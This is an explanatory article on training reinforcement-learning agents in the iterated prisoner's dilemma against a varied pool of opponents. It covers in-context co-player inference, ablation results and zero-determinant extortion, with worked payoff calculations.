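# Training agents to cooperate by playing against a varied pool of other agents

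## The problem of training self-interested agents to cooperate

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Much of the field's work concerns teams with a common goal or opponents in a strict contest. Other situations fall between the two because the participants' interests overlap only in part, as with drivers in traffic, firms in a negotiation, or countries that would each prefer the others to cut emissions. An agent that learns to maximise its own reward here often learns to exploit the others, and when all of them learn this, they all end up worse off. One recent approach changes only which agents an agent trains with. It plays many different opponents, with no labels to identify them, and has to work out from their moves how to respond.

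### Reinforcement learning

An agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what the agent observes. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, whose weights (adjustable numbers) determine how the agent behaves. The agent plays an episode, which is one complete run of the task, and the training algorithm then changes the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Each change is called a weight update, and training consists of many of them. An agent whose weights are still being updated is called a student agent, or student.

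This procedure doesn't refer to other agents. If the environment contains any, they affect the student only through the observations and rewards that their behaviour produces.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard test of cooperation between self-interested agents is a game from the early Cold War. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. In each round both players choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate or to defect. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, the central experiment on training with a varied pool, use the following payoffs, with the row player's score first:

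| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The table is easier to remember as a gift: cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2.

Suppose the game lasts one round. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 2 and cooperating earns 1. If the other player defects, defecting earns 0 and cooperating earns −1. Defecting earns 1 more in both cases, so it is the best response (the behaviour that earns most against a given opponent) to anything the other player might do. Two players who both reason this way get 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating. A game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma.

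A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the one-round game, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. A player who cooperates can always gain by defecting instead, raising their payoff from 1 to 2 if the other player cooperates and from −1 to 0 if the other defects.

Repetition changes this, because players can now reward and punish each other. The best-known strategy for this is tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's previous move. Against a tit-for-tat player, steady cooperation earns 1 in every round, while steady defection earns 2 in the first round and 0 in each round after that. A player who defects once and then cooperates again earns 2, then −1 when the other player retaliates, for a total of 1 over two rounds instead of the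 2 that cooperation would have earned. If the chance of a further round is always above one half, both deviations have a lower expected payoff than steady cooperation, and two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium.

Unfortunately, two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because cooperating with someone who never cooperates lowers a player's payoff by 1 and brings nothing in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, by a "folk theorem" of game theory, for any fraction from 0 to 1 there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate with each other in exactly that share of rounds.

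All of this assumes that the players don't know which round is last. If they do, they should defect in that round, because no punishment can follow. Their choices in the round before it then can't affect what happens in the last one, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. John Nash, who commented on Flood and Dresher's draft, doubted that human players could reason backwards through a hundred moves. Weis and colleagues rely on much the same limitation in small networks. Their games last exactly 100 rounds, which they judge long enough for the networks to behave as though the game had no end.

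### Why independent learners tend to defect

Cooperative equilibria exist, but a student has to find one. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) identifies two obstacles. One is that there are many equilibria. An algorithm that only follows increases in reward can settle on any of them, including the worst, mutual defection, because a student can't raise its score there by changing only its own behaviour.

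The other obstacle is non-stationarity, meaning that the environment changes while the agent is learning about it. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that an action that earned reward in earlier episodes will earn it again. That assumption fails when the environment includes a second learning agent, because each agent's weight updates change the problem the other faces. Worse, the ordinary update ignores the agent's own influence on its opponent's learning. It adjusts the weights to raise the agent's score against the opponent's current policy, without accounting for the fact that defecting now will train the opponent to defect later. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call an agent that updates this way a naive learner. They found that two naive learners, starting from random policies in the endlessly repeated game, learn to defect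 with high probability.

Neither obstacle explains why the drift should be towards defection in particular. A short calculation does, and it comes from Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. Take an opponent that responds only to the other side's last move. Its degree of reciprocity, *r*, is its chance of cooperating after a cooperation minus its chance, *q*, of cooperating after a defection. If a player cooperates in a fraction *x* of rounds, this opponent will in the long run cooperate in a fraction *q* + *rx*. Each of the opponent's cooperative moves is worth 2 to the player and each of the player's own costs 1, so the player's average score per round is

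2(*q* + *rx*) − *x* = 2*q* + (2*r* − 1)*x*.

More cooperation raises an agent's score only if the opponent's degree of reciprocity, *r*, is above one half. Even an opponent that seems friendly can fall below this threshold. For example, if an opponent cooperates 80% of the time after a cooperation and 40% of the time after a defection, its *r* is 0.4. An agent earns 0.6 a round by always cooperating with it and 0.8 by always defecting.

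A network with random starting weights is likely to be well below the threshold, since its moves depend only weakly on the opponent's last move. When two new students play each other, each therefore gets more reward by defecting. As they defect more, the little reciprocity they had tends to disappear, along with any incentive to return to cooperation.

Wolfe and Plotkin followed the same process in simulated populations of 2,500 players, each adjusting its strategy to raise its average payoff against all the others. When every player learned at the same speed, the whole population ended in unconditional defection. When speeds differed, slow learners were still reciprocating after the fast ones had stopped forgiving defections, and this led the population to generous tit-for-tat, which repays cooperation and forgives some defections (about half, at these payoffs). Random noise in the updates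 had a similar effect on a population, but an isolated pair still ended in mutual defection. The players are far simpler than neural networks, so the result is only suggestive, but it shows purely selfish learners reaching cooperation because of who else is in the population.

Language models can fall into the trap too, even though they begin with something like human social norms. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models with standard reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent for its own score. The agents played two games about dividing items and the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with its moves renamed A and B so that the models could not simply recall the famous game. In all three games, average rewards settled at the level that greedy play produces.

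Self-interested agents do not always learn to defect. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) studies Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. The agent trained by self-play against an exact copy of itself and started with estimates that were too optimistic about cooperation. Repeated defection lowered its estimate for defecting until cooperation looked better. The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, the agent moves from constant defection to a cooperative rule called win-stay, lose-shift, under which it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round.

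That proof depends heavily on the payoffs. Under the table above, a player who defects once against win-stay, lose-shift earns 2 and then 0 in the one round of punishment, the same total as two rounds of cooperation. Because the algorithm gives earlier rewards more weight than later ones, defecting is worth more and the cooperative rule cannot be stable. Learning parameters also matter. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes pairs of reinforcement learners that reach high cooperation, low cooperation or complete defection depending on these parameters. Independent learning can therefore produce cooperation, but not reliably.

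### Sequence models and adaptation within an episode

Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift are both memory-one strategies, meaning they set the chance of cooperating based only on the previous round's outcome. Such a strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

A sequence model is a neural network that reads a series of items in order and produces an output that can depend on everything it has read so far. The most familiar kind is the language model, which reads text and predicts what comes next. In the prisoner's dilemma, the series is the record of moves and rewards since the episode began. By round 30, the model has seen 29 rounds of its opponent's play, so it can respond differently to an opponent that has punished every defection than to one that has punished none.

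This is in-context adaptation, a change of behaviour within one episode that is driven by the history so far while the weights stay fixed. It takes only a few rounds, whereas weight updates are slow and happen between episodes. A student built on a sequence model therefore changes on two timescales. The weight updates shape the in-context adaptation, because the weights determine how the network responds to a given history.

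A student could learn about its opponent by defecting once to see how it responds. If the opponent always cooperates, it won't retaliate, and the student can keep defecting to get 2 a round. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, it will retaliate, and the student does best to restore cooperation and get 1 a round. If the opponent always defects, the student can do no better than defect too and get 0. When the opponent's moves are partly random, the student needs more evidence, since one retaliation may be chance but eight retaliations to ten defections probably are not.

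A student that is able to adapt won't necessarily learn to do so in training. If it always meets the same fixed opponent, it can score well by settling into one habit and ignoring the history. The basic argument for changing the opponent from episode to episode is that no single habit works well against all of them, so a student that uses the history scores higher.

### Social dilemmas and games with a shared reward

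Agents can fail to cooperate even when their interests don't conflict. In many games all players receive the same reward, as when two robots carry a table and both succeed or both fail. No player has a reason to defect in such a game, because no player can gain at another's expense. The difficulty is in matching conventions, where a convention is one of several possible ways to coordinate and works only if the partner follows it too.

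The simplest case is two people who meet in a narrow corridor. Each steps to their own left or right. If both choose the same side, they pass and each scores 1; otherwise they collide and each scores 0. "Both left" and "both right" are equally good equilibria. A student that has trained only with a left-stepping partner will have learned a convention that works with that partner, but it will collide with the first right-stepper it meets. Variety among training partners can help here too, but the student only has to detect a partner's habits, not whether the partner might exploit it.

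A designer can turn a social dilemma into a game of this kind by rewarding every agent with the sum of all the scores. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player then gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does, so cooperating is better whatever the other does. Piche and colleagues describe this as the naive cooperative variant of their training method. It has two drawbacks. First, someone must have access to every agent's reward during training, which is unrealistic when, as Meulemans and colleagues point out, different parties must develop their agents separately. Second, a defector can easily exploit an agent that has learned to cooperate unconditionally. Under the original payoffs, the cooperator loses 1 in every round while the defector gains 2. Piche and colleagues found a milder form of this weakness in GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that cooperated so readily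 that greedy agents could exploit it.

### Training against a varied pool

The varied-pool method does not change the social dilemma itself. A student plays complete episodes against opponents from a pool. A mixed pool contains both static opponents, whose rules never change, and other students that are learning at the same time. The student is not told which opponent it faces and sees only the moves and rewards of the current episode. Its reward is only its own score, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates its weights. In the experiment by Weis and colleagues, students in a mixed pool first went through a phase of extortion, each pressing the other to cooperate on unequal terms, and then came to cooperate with one another.

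The student infers its opponent's strategy, for instance that this opponent answers defection with defection. The training includes no instruction to cooperate or be fair, no bonus for mutual cooperation and no penalty for betrayal. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the student still scores highest by defecting in every round, and the training rewards it for learning to do so.

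## One complete training run in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Weis and colleagues ran their experiment in the 100-round game described above. Each student played half of its games against another student and half against a static opponent.

The mixture adapts an earlier design by Meulemans and colleagues, who trained learning-aware agents to account for how their actions change what others learn. These agents played naive learners in some games and each other in the rest, and a single parameter set the chance of meeting a naive learner. Training required identifying the type of opponent in each game, because each type had a different update rule. Weis and colleagues replaced the naive learners with fixed rules and applied the same ordinary update to every game.

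### The static opponents

Each static opponent plays a memory-one strategy. For each new game, the program draws the strategy's five probabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Tit-for-tat requires every probability to be exactly 0 or 1, so a student will sometimes meet a rough approximation of it but practically never an exact copy.

Small differences between these rules can change what a student should do. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability 0.9 after both players cooperated, 0.2 after only it cooperated, 0.6 after only the student cooperated, and 0.3 after both defected. If the student always cooperates, the opponent stops cooperating with probability 0.1 and starts again with probability 0.6. In the long run it cooperates in 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 86%, of rounds, and the student earns 0.71 a round. If the student always defects, the opponent cooperates in 0.3/(0.3 + 0.8),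 or 27%, of rounds, and the student earns 0.55, so cooperating is better. But if the opponent cooperated with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9 after both players cooperated, always cooperating would earn only 0.20, less than the 0.55 from always defecting.

Against most opponents in the pool, the student earns more by always defecting than by always cooperating. Always cooperating earns more only if it raises the opponent's rate of cooperation by more than 50 percentage points, and only about 7% of randomly drawn opponents respond that strongly. Averaged over all opponents, always defecting earns 1 per round and always cooperating earns 0. The student can often do better than either by letting its move depend on the previous round's outcome.

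### What the student sees

The student isn't told which opponent it faces and can use only the record of the current game. Its network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small sequence model that reads the game one round at a time and stores its memory of the rounds so far as 128 numbers.

A long memory helps the student learn how its opponent plays, even when the opponent remembers only one round. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) summarises a result that William Press and Freeman Dyson proved in 2012: against an opponent with a short memory, any strategy with a longer memory scores the same as some strategy with a short one. A student that already knew its opponent's five probabilities would therefore need to look back only one round. But the student doesn't know them and has to estimate them from earlier rounds. If a game's 100 rounds were spread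 evenly over the four possible outcomes, the student would see the opponent respond to each about 25 times, which is enough to estimate each probability to within roughly 0.1.

### The run and its result

Weis and colleagues trained students with two algorithms. Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) is a standard method that makes moves more likely when they lead to more reward than the network predicted. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which they introduced, trains the network to predict how games unfold and then favours moves with higher predicted reward.

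A PPI run begins with pretraining on 200,000 games between pairs of random static agents. In each of the 30 phases that follow, the student plays 20,000 games against the mixed pool, and the program trains the network on these games and those from earlier phases. A2C has no pretraining and learns only from its own games.

By the eighth PPI phase, students mostly defected against static opponents that didn't resemble tit-for-tat. Against other students, they first tried to get the larger share, then cooperated more as the game went on. A2C students behaved in much the same way partway through their training. By the end, students of both kinds had converged to cooperation with each other. Weis and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds, which vary the starting weights and the random draws, and found the same outcome.

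This result is striking because each student played half its games against opponents that mostly reward defection and the other half against an agent with the same selfish objective.

### Two changes that end in defection

Weis and colleagues ran two ablations, repeating the experiment with one part of the method removed or changed, to find out what produces the cooperation. Each ablation ended in mutual defection with both algorithms.

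The first ablation removed the static opponents, so that a student played every game against one other student. The students defected, as earlier work would predict, because this is close to the usual setting for independent learners. The result shows that the static opponents matter but not why, since removing them also removes the variety, the need to identify an opponent, and every opponent that rewards cooperation.

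The comparison has a further flaw for PPI, because Weis and colleagues also changed the pretraining data. They replaced the games between static agents with sequences of purely random moves. No move in these sequences depends on the one before, so the degree of reciprocity is zero and cooperating never brings anything back. A PPI student in this ablation therefore started with evidence that cooperation is pointless, while the student in the main run had been pretrained on 200,000 games in which players respond to each other. Either the changed pretraining or the lack of static opponents could have caused the defection. A PPI run with the original pretraining and no static opponents would separate these two explanations. The A2C result is better evidence that the pool itself is needed, because A2C students have no pretraining to change.

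The second ablation kept the mixed pool but identified the opponent at the start of each game by giving the student a label of ten numbers. For a static opponent, these were the logarithms of its probabilities of cooperating and of defecting in each of the five situations, so the label specified the opponent's whole rule before the first move. For another student, all ten numbers were zero. No static opponent could have that label, because a log probability of zero means a probability of one, and an opponent can't be certain both to cooperate and to defect. The label therefore always distinguished students from static opponents.

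### Is inference the critical factor?

Weis and colleagues conclude that in-context inference, working out the opponent's strategy from the moves so far, is a critical factor in the cooperation. A student that has the opponent's rule in its input has no reason to learn to infer it, so it doesn't adapt during the game. On their account, this adaptation lets two students draw each other into cooperating.

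The labels changed two things. They made inference unnecessary against static opponents, and they also let the network treat students as a separate case. A network that receives ten zeros whenever it faces a student can learn one way of playing for that input and another for everything else. Its games against students then become much like those in the ablation without static opponents, where students also defected. Another possible explanation for the defection is therefore that the labels separated the two cases. On this view, a student that can't identify its opponents has to use one policy for both kinds, so what it learns from static opponents that reciprocate carries over to its games with other students. The loss of inference may have been incidental.

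Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that rational players can cooperate in a game with a known last round if one is unsure what kind of player the other is. If each is certain that the other is rational, both defect throughout. But suppose the second player thinks there is some chance, *q*, that the first can play only tit-for-tat. The first player then has a reputation to protect, because defecting on a cooperator would reveal that it is rational, and both would defect from then on.

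With the payoffs used by Weis and colleagues, that defection brings the first player at most 2 in total. Keeping up the pretence costs at most 1 in the current round and, with *n* rounds left, leaves the player with at least *q*(*n* − 2) − 5 from the rest of the game. Keeping it up is therefore certainly better when

*q*(*n* − 2) − 6 > 2, or *n* > 8/*q* + 2.

If *q* is one half, the first player will imitate tit-for-tat while more than 18 rounds remain, which is the first 82 rounds of a 100-round game. The bound is loose, so cooperation may last longer.

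This matches the ablation's pattern of cooperation under doubt and defection once the doubt is gone, but it is only an analogy. The static opponents of Weis and colleagues are random rules, few of which resemble tit-for-tat. If we count only the 7% of these against which steady cooperation is worthwhile, they make up 3.5% of a student's games, and the formula requires about 230 rounds, more than twice the length of the game. Rational players also defect under certainty because they reason back from the last round, which these small networks apparently don't do. And the players in the model still make inferences, revising their beliefs about each other as they watch the moves.

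Experiments with people give the theory some support. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had subjects play a series of ten-round games and varied the chance that the opponent was a computer playing tit-for-tat. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, report in their review that cooperation was highest when this chance was 50%, and significantly lower when it was 0.1% or when there was no computer. But they also describe a 2015 experiment by Cox and colleagues, in which players took turns to move and the first mover could see how the second had behaved in earlier games. This should have reduced cooperation if doubt about the opponent sustained it, but cooperation rose. People are also an imperfect guide to selfish students. Andreoni and Miller found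 steady cooperation even among subjects who played 200 single rounds and had no chance to build a reputation, and they took this to suggest that some people are altruistic.

In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 reinforcement learners that chose their own partners for the prisoner's dilemma. In some runs, each agent also saw its partner's index number. When agents could otherwise see only the partner's last action, adding the number pushed mutual cooperation below 30%, well under the level without it, because it let defectors pick out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliated. When agents could see the partner's last five or ten actions, cooperation with the number was above 50%, and adding the number no longer made a statistically significant difference.

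Some of this favours the rival explanation, since agents that saw only one past action, and so could infer very little, cooperated about as much as those that saw ten, as long as identities were hidden. But the fading effect is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which labels always do harm, because the students of Weis and colleagues could see the entire game and still defected once they had labels. Hiding identities was not enough to produce cooperation either. When Son and colleagues assigned partners at random, most of their densely connected populations ended in complete mutual defection, even though no agent knew whom it was facing. Those populations contained only learners, with no static opponents to reward reciprocity.

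Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gives a simple example of how a mixture of opponents could teach reciprocity. A student whose opponents are half always-defect and half tit-for-tat will learn to reciprocate, defecting against the first kind and cooperating with the second. Two selfish students don't give each other this variety, because both soon defect. Baker therefore varied the rewards. In each training game the agents shared a random amount of their reward with each other, and they could observe that amount only through noise. Baker then tested them with purely selfish rewards, in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs were double those above. They cooperated with each other and punished defectors. Agents trained with greater uncertainty learned to cooperate sooner, and an ablation showed that it was crucial for the agents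 to have different information about their relationship. This again suggests that uncertainty about the other player is what produces cooperation, although Baker's agents had recurrent memories and may well have relied on inference too.

Students seem unlikely to learn a plain tit-for-tat reflex from a pool of random rules. Wolfe and Plotkin analyzed a selfish learner that has a two-number reactive rule and faces opponents whose rules are uniformly random. When cooperation is worth twice its cost, as it is here, the learner gains by cooperating less, whatever rule it starts from. In their populations, slow learners reversed this early decline in cooperation by becoming less forgiving, but static opponents can't change. The static opponents' rules here have four probabilities after the opening move instead of two, so the calculation doesn't transfer exactly, but it suggests that a random pool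 on its own teaches a simple reactive student to defect.

A student can learn something better from such a pool only if it can tell the few opponents that reward cooperation from the many that don't, which requires the history of play. This counts against the simplest form of the rival explanation and in favour of Weis and colleagues. But their account also depends on hidden identity. They argue that static opponents force a student to stay adaptive, and that this adaptiveness then affects its games with other students. That follows only if the student can't stop adapting when it meets another student. Most plausibly, the pool teaches students to infer what kind of opponent they face, and hidden identity makes them use this skill on each other.

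Weis and colleagues also took two students that had already learned to extort and had them play only each other, so there was no uncertainty about the kind of opponent each faced. The pair moved towards cooperation, although with A2C some pairs later fell back into defection. Hidden identity may therefore matter for getting students to influence each other, or for keeping them doing so, but not for the final move to cooperation.

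### Ablations that would separate the explanations

The labels combined two pieces of information, the static opponent's rule and whether the opponent was a student. An experiment could supply them separately.

| Static opponent's rule | Student or static? | If inference is what matters | If a shared policy is what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Hidden | Cooperation (observed) | Cooperation (observed) |
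| Given | Given | Defection (observed) | Defection (observed) |
| Hidden | Given | Cooperation | Defection |
| Given | Hidden | Defection | Cooperation |

The condition in the third row is easy to run because it needs only one extra input, set to 1 for a student and 0 for a static opponent. Students would still learn to infer, because they would have to work out each static opponent's rule from its moves. If they still defected against each other, learning to infer would not be enough to produce cooperation without hidden identity. Cooperation between them would be strong evidence against the rival explanation.

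The fourth row is harder because students would need labels that look like those of static opponents. One way would be to summarise each student's recent play as five probabilities in the usual format. The summary would be inexact, since a student's play depends on more than the last round. The network might learn to spot students by the mismatch between the summary and their actual play, but a clear result would still be informative.

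The model of Kreps and colleagues suggests another variation, in which only one of two students knows that the other is a student. Cooperation survives in the model because the player who knows the truth does better by acting as though deceived. Exposing the other player would end the cooperation that benefits them both. In the labelled runs of Weis and colleagues, both students always knew that they were playing another student.

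### Limits of the experiment

The experiment covers one game with one set of payoffs, and the payoffs probably affect the result. Wolfe and Plotkin varied the ratio of benefit to cost in their simulated populations and found that cooperation became more common as the ratio rose, but that at some ratios no spread of learning speeds could sustain it. Weis and colleagues used only a ratio of 2. They also drew static opponents in only one way and split the pool evenly between its two groups.

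Every game had exactly two players, so a student that retaliated always punished the agent that had defected. In a larger group, withdrawing cooperation also hurts agents that did not defect, and the student would have to work out several strategies at once.

Network size matters because the games have a fixed length. A larger network might learn to count the rounds, and agents could then learn to defect in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on.

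The A2C result also depended on tuning. For each A2C experiment, Weis and colleagues searched over the learning rate, reward scaling and several other settings, and reported the best-performing combination. The ten seeds show that cooperation is repeatable with the chosen settings, but not how often it would appear with other settings.

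## Why learning to adapt leads to extortion and then to cooperation

Weis and colleagues trace the cooperation in their mixed pool to students learning to adapt during a game, which they learn by playing varied opponents. Other students can exploit this, because an agent that always shifts towards whatever earns it the most reward will cooperate even on bad terms if the alternative is worse. Each student therefore learns to extort its opponents by pressing such terms on them. When two students that have learned this play each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating.

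Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents pressed naive learners to accept unequal terms. Weis and colleagues built on this finding, proposing that adaptation within a game could stand in for a naive learner's slower weight updates. Each student would then be easy to influence during a game, just as a naive learner is over many games. At the same time, the student's own weight updates would teach it to influence others.

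They tested the links of this chain in separate training runs, with ten random seeds for PPI and five for A2C.

### Learning to adapt to static opponents

In the first run, students played only static opponents with random rules. Weis and colleagues then had the trained students play specific fixed strategies. With both algorithms, students moved quickly to the best response within each game.

Such a student responds only to its own score. It will cooperate with any opponent that rewards cooperation well enough, even if that opponent earns far more than it does. The opponent can therefore look for the behaviour that gives up the least of its own score while still making cooperation the student's best response.

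### Extortion

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) worked out how far a player can exploit an opponent that adapts. An extorter plays so that the opponent's best response is to cooperate, but the extorter keeps the larger share of the gains.

Suppose an extorter cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperated, and never cooperates after the other player defected. Against a player that always cooperates, the extorter earns 1 in the 5/7 of rounds where it cooperates and 2 in the rest, an average of 9/7. The cooperator earns 1 in the same 5/7 of rounds and −1 in the others, an average of 3/7. That is less than half of what it would earn from mutual cooperation, but if it switched to constant defection, the extorter would stop cooperating too and both would earn 0.

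The extorter gets three times as much as the other player, whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates in a fraction *x* of rounds, the extorter cooperates in a fraction 5*x*/7. Each cooperative move lowers the payoff of the player who makes it by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the other player averages 10*x*/7 − *x* = 3*x*/7, and the extorter averages 2*x* − 5*x*/7 = 9*x*/7. The other player can raise both payoffs by cooperating more, but can't change the ratio between them.

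Press and Dyson call this ratio of three the extortion factor, and they gave a method for enforcing any factor of 1 or more. For a factor of 3, the method is to subtract three times the other player's score from the extorter's score in each possible round, then divide by a constant large enough to turn the results into changes in probability, which here is 7.

| Previous round | Extorter's score minus 3 × other's | Divided by 7 | Extorter's chance of cooperating next |
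|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 − 3 = −2 | −2/7 | 5/7 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 − 6 = −7 | −1 | 0 |
| Only the other cooperated | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5/7 | 5/7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the change in the extorter's chance of cooperating from one round to the next, where the starting value is 1 if it has just cooperated and 0 if it has just defected. Over a long game these changes must average to zero, because a rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The second column must then average to zero as well, so the extorter's average score is three times the other player's. This is true however the other player chooses its moves. Press and Dyson proved the result differently, by showing that the extorter can force a certain determinant to be zero, so they named the wider family zero-determinant strategies. Each of these strategies enforces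 a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores.

The same argument shows that 100 rounds are enough for extortion to work. The extorter's chance of cooperating can change by at most 1 between the start and end of the game, so its expected total is within 7 points of three times the other player's, or within 0.07 points per round.

Some extorters are greedier than others. Suppose an extorter cooperates with probability *p* after its opponent cooperates and never after its opponent defects. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extorter's average payoff is 2 − *p*, and the opponent's is 2*p* − 1.

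| *p* | Extorter's average | Cooperator's average | Extortion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5/7 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | no limit |

The top row is tit-for-tat, the fair case. In the bottom row the other player gains nothing by cooperating, so an extorter of this kind must keep *p* above one half.

### Why an adapting opponent gives in

Press and Dyson considered an opponent that improves its score in small steps without considering why the extorter plays as it does. Suppose this opponent starts by always defecting against the factor-3 extorter. Raising its chance of cooperating after mutual defection increases its average score at a rate of 3/7 per unit of probability, so its first steps are towards cooperation.

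Press and Dyson also simulated the opponent's adaptation from start to finish, using an extortion factor of 5 and the more common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3. They tried ten opponents that differed in how easily they could change each of their four probabilities. All ten ended up cooperating every round, which gave the extorter an average of 3.94 a round and the opponent 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens, but no opponent got stuck partway in any of the many other cases they tried.

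Adapting faster doesn't help the opponent of a fixed zero-determinant strategy. Press and Dyson proved that for any strategy that changes during the game, some unchanging strategy does at least as well against it. This applies to networks that adapt within a game as well as those that change between games.

Refusing to cooperate might help. A player that realises the extorter could change its strategy can accept 0 for a while and hold out for better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Holding out is pointless if the extorter's rule is fixed. An experiment reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) fits this reasoning. People played against computer programs, and the extortionate programs did better than generous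 ones when the game was long enough and the people knew they were facing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

A naive learner can't deliberately keep defecting to pressure the other agent into changing its strategy, because its updates treat that strategy as fixed. If it keeps defecting, it does so only because it hasn't yet learned that cooperating earns more reward.

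### Training agents to extort

Press and Dyson derived extortion with algebra. Meulemans and colleagues showed that an agent can also learn it. They began with a simplified version of the problem in which every agent had a memory-one strategy. This let them compute exactly how each change to a strategy affected an agent's score, instead of estimating the effect from play. A naive learner kept adjusting its strategy to raise its own score, while a learning-aware agent maximised its total score over the course of the naive learner's learning. The learning-aware agent learned to extort, even when it started by always defecting.

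Meulemans and colleagues found that an agent that always defects benefits at first from raising only one of the probabilities in its strategy, the chance of cooperating after a round in which it defected and the naive learner cooperated. Raising it rewards the naive learner for cooperating, so the naive learner cooperates more often. An update that ignores the other agent's learning would include the reward lost by cooperating but not this later benefit.

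Meulemans and colleagues then tested how well the formula for zero-determinant extortion fits these learned strategies. It fit the strategies from 64 runs well and 64 random strategies badly. The researchers didn't expect a perfect fit, because the formula concerns long-run scores against an opponent whose strategy no longer changes, whereas the learning-aware agents also earned rewards while the naive learner was still changing.

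Neural networks trained on ordinary experience learned something similar. A learning-aware agent played 20 successive games of ten rounds each against a naive learner that updated its weights after every game. The agent got the naive learner to defect rarely in the early games, then exploited it towards the end, when there was little future play left to protect. The naive learner's adaptation makes this possible, as in the worked example, though the split isn't a constant three to one.

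Meulemans and colleagues also tried a game in which cooperating takes many coordinated moves. Two players collect apples on a small grid, and the apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river. A player can also "zap" the other, freezing it for a few steps. Learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. The naive learners did more than their share of the work but still earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods, so extortion can leave its victim better off than the conflict it replaces.

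All of these victims learned through weight updates. To test whether an agent that adapts only within a game can also be extorted, Weis and colleagues froze the weights of the student that had learned to adapt to static opponents, then trained a new student against it alone. The new student learned to extort it. Because the frozen student's weights never changed, the new student could influence it only through how it responded to moves in the current game. This is the most direct evidence that in-context adaptation can take the naive learner's place.

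The PPI extorter earned about 0.9 a round and the A2C extorter about 1.25. The PPI figure is below the 1 a round that mutual cooperation yields, so the frozen adapter can't have cooperated fully throughout. This is still extortion because the split is unequal. An agent that always cooperated would have done much worse, because the adapter's best response would be to defect.

Weis and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the frozen PPI adapter is harder to exploit, or because A2C is better at finding ways to exploit an opponent. Each extorter played an adapter trained with the same algorithm as itself, so we can't tell these explanations apart from the scores. Training an A2C student against the frozen PPI adapter, and a PPI student against the frozen A2C adapter, would separate them.

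They also noticed that the A2C extorter's results followed an irregular pattern over the course of a game, and they suspect that it had learned a complex adversarial strategy against that particular frozen network. The score isn't enough to confirm this, since a zero-determinant extorter with a factor of 2.5 would also earn 1.25 from a full cooperator. If they are right, the strategy may fail against other networks, and then it would put no general pressure on opponents to cooperate.

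Plotting the pairs of scores that the trained PPI and A2C extorters produce against many random opponents would show how close each comes to extortion in the strict sense. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) made this kind of plot for other strategies in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*. For an extorter all the points lie on a straight line, while for win-stay, lose-shift they spread over an area.

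### Why two extorters don't stay deadlocked

Two extorters with fixed rules do badly together. If both use the rule with probability 5/7, each is only 5/7 as likely to cooperate as the other was in the round before, so both eventually stop cooperating. Even if both cooperate in the first round, each one's chance of cooperating is below 4% ten rounds later, and from then on they earn almost nothing.

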